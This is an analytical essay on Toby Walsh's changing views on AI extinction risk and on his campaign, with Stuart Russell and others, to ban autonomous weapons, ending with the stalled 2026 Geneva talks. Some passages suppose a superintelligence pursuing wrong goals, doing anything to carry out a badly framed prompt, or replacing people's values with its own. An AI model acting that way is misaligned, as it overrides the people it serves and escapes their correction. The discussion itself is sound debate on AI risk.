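Bostrom's thesis shows only that a clever machine *could* have bad goals. Language models learn a good deal about human values from enormous amounts of human writing, so Walsh could argue that real systems will tend to be wiser than the thesis suggests. Bensinger and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. Either way, the outcome would depend on how people train the machine. Walsh's claim that wisdom arrives with intelligence is also hard to reconcile with his remark, a few lines later, that you can see intelligence's "very real limitations"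 by spending time at a university.

He argues next that we already live with superintelligence in the form of institutions. No individual knows how to make an iPhone, but the people at Apple collectively do, and companies and governments have not ended human affairs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company can decide things only as fast as its people can meet and cannot copy its best engineer overnight. Its people also need breathable air, and they can resign, leak documents or go to prison. Those are some of the main reasons companies remain under control, and none of them would apply to a machine. Walsh's own example of Facebook shows that an institution can pursue a harmful target for years even with people at every level.

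His last reason is that competition would keep AIs in check, as it does with eight billion people, or with Apple and Samsung. This works when the competitors are roughly equal, so it relies on his earlier argument that no machine will suddenly get far ahead of the rest. Even evenly matched machines might restrain only each other. Competition between car makers kept any one of them from dominating, but it didn't protect horses, whose fate Walsh uses as a warning about jobs.

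### *God AI*

Walsh takes the danger much more seriously in his 2026 book. Bill Browne, reviewing it for The Point in September, writes that it explains why people are "rightly concerned" that AI could lead to human extinction. Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime. If the brain, which is three pounds of wrinkled fat, can think, he sees no reason why silicon chips, which are made from sand, cannot. He also gives reasons why superintelligence might be out of reach. For instance, bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines that they could create something smarter than a bee, so he questions why we should assume that humans can create something smarter than themselves.

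The King Midas problem shows how far the book has moved from the magazine article. In the extract that Walsh and Osborne published on 5 December, the danger is that someone gives an advanced AI a badly thought-out prompt and the machine does anything to carry it out. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) had already introduced the idea with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that smears a kitten's mess across the carpet as it cleans. The vacuum cleaner makes this mistake because it lacks intelligence. A superintelligence would make it only if it lacked the wisdom to see what the person really wanted, or had no interest in it. Walsh's first reason in Big Issue ruled out such a combination of great intelligence with either failing.

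Walsh's remedy is alignment, which raises the question of whose values AI should have. When he said at the 2025 Sydney Writers' Festival that "we have to align AI with our values", the novelist Jeanette Winterson pointed to Gaza and Ukraine and asked "what values?", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*. She suggested that AI might improve our values instead. But if an AI replaced people's values with ones it considered better, those people would find it hard to tell apart from a misaligned AI.

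The longest chapter of *God AI* is about existential risks in general, and Browne thinks it is the weakest. Walsh looks for lessons in past mass extinctions and in remote threats such as cobalt bombs, which are nuclear weapons designed to spread lasting fallout, and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Browne would have preferred more on war, famine and disease, which could kill billions without ending the species. That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but a chapter on extinction has to cover threats that could kill everyone. The larger difficulty is that a superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, might adapt when people try to stop it. Walsh finds the lessons "disappointingly modest". A year earlier, in his review of *The Shortest History of AI*, Dao had traced Walsh's optimism to a faith in learning from the past.

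Walsh also criticises the people who made AI extinction a popular subject. He links their fears to "TESCREAL", an acronym for overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and describes their members as "white male geeks". As Browne notes, this does not explain why their fears are wrong if Walsh's are credible. Their backgrounds might explain why they worry more about extinction than about low wages, but do not show whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill people. Walsh is more persuasive when he accuses AI's promoters of overrating intelligence and neglecting power. He again uses corporations as his example, this time to show where power already lies.

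None of this is a full reversal. Walsh's 2016 paper was about runaway AI, and in it he never argued that superhuman machines would be safe. He could still accept all six of its arguments and warn of extinction in *God AI*, because a misaligned machine might be dangerous even if progress were slow. The book's Apple Books description mentions what happens "when AI hits the singularity", but publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so it is poor evidence that Walsh has changed his mind about an intelligence explosion.

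Walsh has changed his view of extinction risk, not just his emphasis. Within a year or so, he went from telling readers not to worry too much about existential risk to writing a book about it. An earlier sign of the change was his warning, reported in the notes for an undated SBS podcast, that AI assistants might pose an existential threat if we are not careful. But he has not come to expect the worst. The American publisher's description of the book presents disaster and great benefit as equally real possibilities, with the benefit depending on proper regulation.

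Walsh has also pressed Australian politicians to be tougher on AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to a parliamentary inquiry into AI (The Queenslander, *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up*, 2026). On 7 October, Walsh wrote in the Guardian that it was "disappointing" that the committee had not asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions. Two weeks later, Walsh appeared before the committee himself, and its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions, according to Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026). Duniam had a point, but the exchange also supports Walsh's complaint, because a committee that needs a professor to write its questions for AI companies will struggle to regulate them.

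## Why does Walsh want autonomous weapons banned, and what has the campaign achieved?

Walsh has campaigned against autonomous weapons for much longer than he has warned about extinction. Here too, his first concern is machines that aren't intelligent enough. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he said he feared that armies would give life-and-death decisions to machines that cannot follow the laws of war, and that war would later become industrial. He wants a treaty like the ones against chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Eleven years after his first open letter, no such treaty exists, although governments agreed in November 2026 to start working on rules.

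### Which weapons would a ban cover?

That letter, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced, gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because a person makes all the targeting decisions. The proposed ban therefore didn't cover the Predator drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan, but Walsh warned, according to UNSW, that it "would take very little to take the human out of the loop".

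The signatories also limited the ban to offensive weapons. Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, approves of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because nobody could decide in time. He would ban the Samsung sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which he says has a range of four kilometres and can kill anyone who steps into the zone.

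But a robot that guards a border is defensive in the ordinary sense. Walsh seems to be distinguishing the Phalanx, which shoots at missiles, from the sentry, which shoots at people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that Walsh works with, now makes this distinction. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), the campaign asked for meaningful human control over all weapons, a ban on weapons that people can't properly control, and a ban on weapons that target people. The table applies both versions of the ban to some examples.

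| Weapon | What chooses the target | 2015 letter | 2025 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | Allowed | Allowed |
| Phalanx gun | A computer, against missiles | Allowed | Allowed if people can control it |
| Border sentry robot | A computer, against people | Banned, on Walsh's reading | Banned |
| Quadcopter that hunts people | A computer | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that hunts tanks | A computer | Banned | Depends on the level of control |

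Campaigners want meaningful human control, a standard under which a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. In a statement to a UN meeting in April 2018, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), the campaign called this requirement and a ban "two sides of the same coin". The US Defense Department's revised rules set a lower threshold, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, because the level of control the department considers appropriate could sometimes be "little to none" (Fortune, 2023).

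People who agree on the standard may still disagree about whether a weapon meets it. Ryan Gariepy, chief technology officer of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics and a supporter of the campaign, asked what a person authorises when they switch on such a system. They might be authorising the release of one weapon, or the pursuit of a target for a set period. The longer the period and the wider the area, the less the person knows about what the weapon will hit.

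### The letters and the boycott

The 2015 letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Walsh helped to draft it, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised it. Russell and Walsh launched it on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". About 20,000 people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but only about 3,000 were researchers in AI or robotics. The signatories also wanted to protect their field. They wrote that most chemists don't want to build chemical weapons, and that most AI researchers don't want a few people to cause a public backlash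 against AI by building weapons with it.

That October, Walsh gave a TEDx talk in Berlin, "How can you stop killer robots", and on 20 October he was due to speak at the UN in New York. The campaign held the New York event alongside a General Assembly committee, so Walsh's role was to lobby diplomats, not to take part in their negotiations. UNSW's announcement that he would "address the United Nations" makes the event sound more official than it was. Robohub's *Fully autonomous weapons* (2015) lists the other speakers, including Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines.

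In December 2016, 123 countries agreed unanimously to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons, and Walsh later said the 2015 letter had helped bring this about. It may have helped by showing diplomats that the people who understood the technology best were worried about it. But UN discussions had started in 2014, and Communications of the ACM reported that the letter followed a UN meeting in April 2015. The campaign was also older than the letter, so nobody can say how much the researchers added to the existing pressure.

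The formal talks were due to begin in August 2017, but the first meeting was cancelled because some states had not paid their UN contributions. Walsh thought the public should be angry that the talks had stalled over "a few hundred thousand dollars". That week he released a second letter, signed by 116 founders of AI or robotics companies from 26 countries, including Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

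The press release in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) said the founders were urging the UN to ban the weapons. As the World Economic Forum pointed out in *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons*, the letter was more cautious. It asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", while Walsh said in interviews that a ban was the best way. The talks began that November, but the UN had already set that date when the founders wrote the letter.

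Walsh next targeted KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, which opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February 2018. Korean newspapers reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons, and Walsh had heard of four such projects, including a submarine. Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) threatened a boycott in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

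Walsh had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March. In April, when the boycott threat was about to become public, KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised almost exactly what the letter demanded. He said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Walsh at first said this left "some questions unanswered", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018). Five days later the researchers accepted the assurances and dropped the boycott, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported.

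The boycott is the clearest case of Walsh's actions having an effect, but it is harder to know whether it stopped any weapon from being built. Shin denied that KAIST had ever planned to build one, and the researchers took his word for it. Unmanned navigation is useful in both armed and unarmed submarines, and Hanwha was free to do the same work elsewhere.

### Cheap weapons and mass killing

The 2015 signatories argued mainly that an arms race would put autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. If one major power developed the weapons, others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons do not need materials that are expensive and hard to obtain, so mass production would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach such people through the black market.

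Russell adds an argument about scale. An attack with 10,000 remotely piloted drones needs many trained people to choose the targets, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody, whereas one person could launch 10,000 autonomous drones. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports Russell's suggestion that one person could kill many thousands of people with tiny robots, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a bomb, they could also pick out members of one ethnic group. The argument about scale is probably the strongest one for a ban, because it would hold even if the machines never hit the wrong target.

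The main objection is that if the weapons are that cheap and easy to make, a treaty won't stop them. Evan Ackerman argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing". Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes his article at length. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who signed the 2015 letter, also told IEEE Spectrum that anyone can drop a bomb from a shop-bought drone, and that a country that obeyed a ban might be unable to defend itself against those that ignored it.

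A ban could still make mass-produced autonomous weapons harder to get, even if it never stopped terrorists from building their own. A terrorist with a workshop might build ten killer drones, but an attack with thousands of reliable ones would probably need a factory and an arms industry willing to sell them.

Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely. Leaders hesitate to start a war partly because their own soldiers will die in it, and they might hesitate less if they could send machines. Ackerman replied that killing has been getting easier ever since someone found they could throw a rock instead of walking up and punching a person. The campaigners' argument may be correct, but it applies to unmanned weapons in general, including remotely piloted drones, which protect a country's soldiers just as well and which the campaign doesn't want to ban.

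### Could a machine be a better soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had worked on the question for almost ten years, made the best-known case against an immediate ban in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. He argued that human soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, fear, frustration and inexperience, whereas anger would not cloud a robot's judgement. Because a robot need not protect itself, it could hold its fire when unsure who somebody is. It could also combine information from more sources than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin admitted that engineers had hard problems to solve first, such as recognising people who are wounded or surrendering. But he thought that if robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, there might be a moral duty to use them. He preferred a moratorium to a ban.

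Ackerman made the same point with self-driving cars, arguing that you should let a car drive if it is 5 per cent more likely to keep you safe than you are, even though it will sometimes crash.

Walsh's first replies to this were not his best. He cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by drone strikes were not the intended target, and predicted that the figure would be "much worse" without a human. But humans made those decisions, so the figure supports Arkin's argument at least as much as Walsh's. He also argued that it would take decades to program a robot to behave ethically, which justifies waiting but not a permanent ban. His point that any program can be hacked applies to remotely piloted drones too.

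Russell, Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a better answer in their August 2015 reply to Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum. They argued that supporters of ethical robots cannot assume both that the trained soldiers of civilised countries break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists will keep to those rules when they deploy robots. Arkin's robot spares civilians because its owner wants it to, and another owner could remove that restraint and still use the robot.

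Arkin's supporters could reply that such an owner would also ignore a ban, so only the careful armies would give up their robots. Who is right then depends on whether warlords could get the weapons without the careful armies' research. If they could, Arkin has the better argument. But if that research produces the designs and factories that later supply everyone else, a ban might save more civilians than Arkin's robots would.

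Walsh also objects to autonomous weapons on principle. He told Times Higher Education that giving a machine the decision over who lives or dies "crosses an ethical red line", and the campaign argues that no algorithm can recognise that a human being has dignity. People who share this intuition will want a ban even if robots make fewer mistakes, but others will question whether it matters to the victim that a machine made the decision.

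Responsibility is a more practical matter, because nobody can punish a robot for killing civilians, just as nobody can punish the software used in courts. Steven Umbrello, an ethicist of technology, replies that the commanders who deployed the weapon and the engineers who designed it remain accountable, according to the Prindle Institute. That is right in principle, but a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon did may have a good defence, and so may each of the engineers. Gariepy proposed auditable fail-safes that would show who authorised an attack. These would also help with ordinary drones, and they don't require a ban.

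### Would a ban work?

Walsh's favourite precedent is the UN protocol on blinding lasers. He writes that nobody can uninvent the technology, but stigma keeps arms companies from selling such weapons. He also points out that a ban can be worth having even if some countries break it. Anti-personnel mines still exist despite the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, but states have destroyed 40 million of them.

Armies probably gave up little under the laser ban, since they have many other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomy is far more useful to them. For example, jamming the radio link stops a remotely piloted drone but not one that can find its own target. The landmine treaty has also weakened since Walsh wrote, because five countries bordering Russia felt threatened and decided in 2025 to leave it.

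A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for a chemical stockpile, but the difference between a drone that needs human permission to fire and one that does not may be a few lines of code. In 2017, Gariepy, the first person to sign that year's letter, admitted that he had not found any feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to check. He hoped that a shared belief that wars should not be fought this way would put pressure on governments even without a formal ban. Walsh's laser example also relies on stigma, which works best before armies depend on a weapon.

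### The talks in 2026

Support among governments has grown. Nineteen states wanted a ban in August 2017. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) published the campaign's list of 26, which included China, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count for November 2026. That count is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because a binding agreement could regulate the weapons without banning all of them.

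The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can stop the other 127. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the United States and Russia had together prevented progress towards a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda of the convention's review conference in Geneva on the first day, 16 November 2026, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The US proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported that month.

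On 21 November the conference reached a compromise. Governments will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but have not decided whether it will be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Walsh's book and talks that autumn were about extinction.

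Autonomous weapons have come into use before diplomats have reached an agreement on them. Russell wrote that armies were already using them in some conflicts. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones that could strike targets independently had appeared in a few places, but not on a wide scale. The 2015 signatories were therefore right that the technology was "years, not decades" away, but the cheap, ubiquitous weapon they feared has not arrived.

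The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. That is before the Geneva deadline, so the US may already have a command organised around these systems when it has to decide what limits to accept.

Supporters of a treaty could stop waiting for consensus. Countries negotiated the landmine treaty outside the convention after talks there failed to produce a full ban. Another route is the General Assembly, which decides by vote and held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Russia and the US could not block a treaty made in either way, but they would not have to sign it. If they didn't sign, the treaty would have to influence them by making the weapons shameful to build and sell, which is how Walsh hopes a ban would affect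 arms companies.
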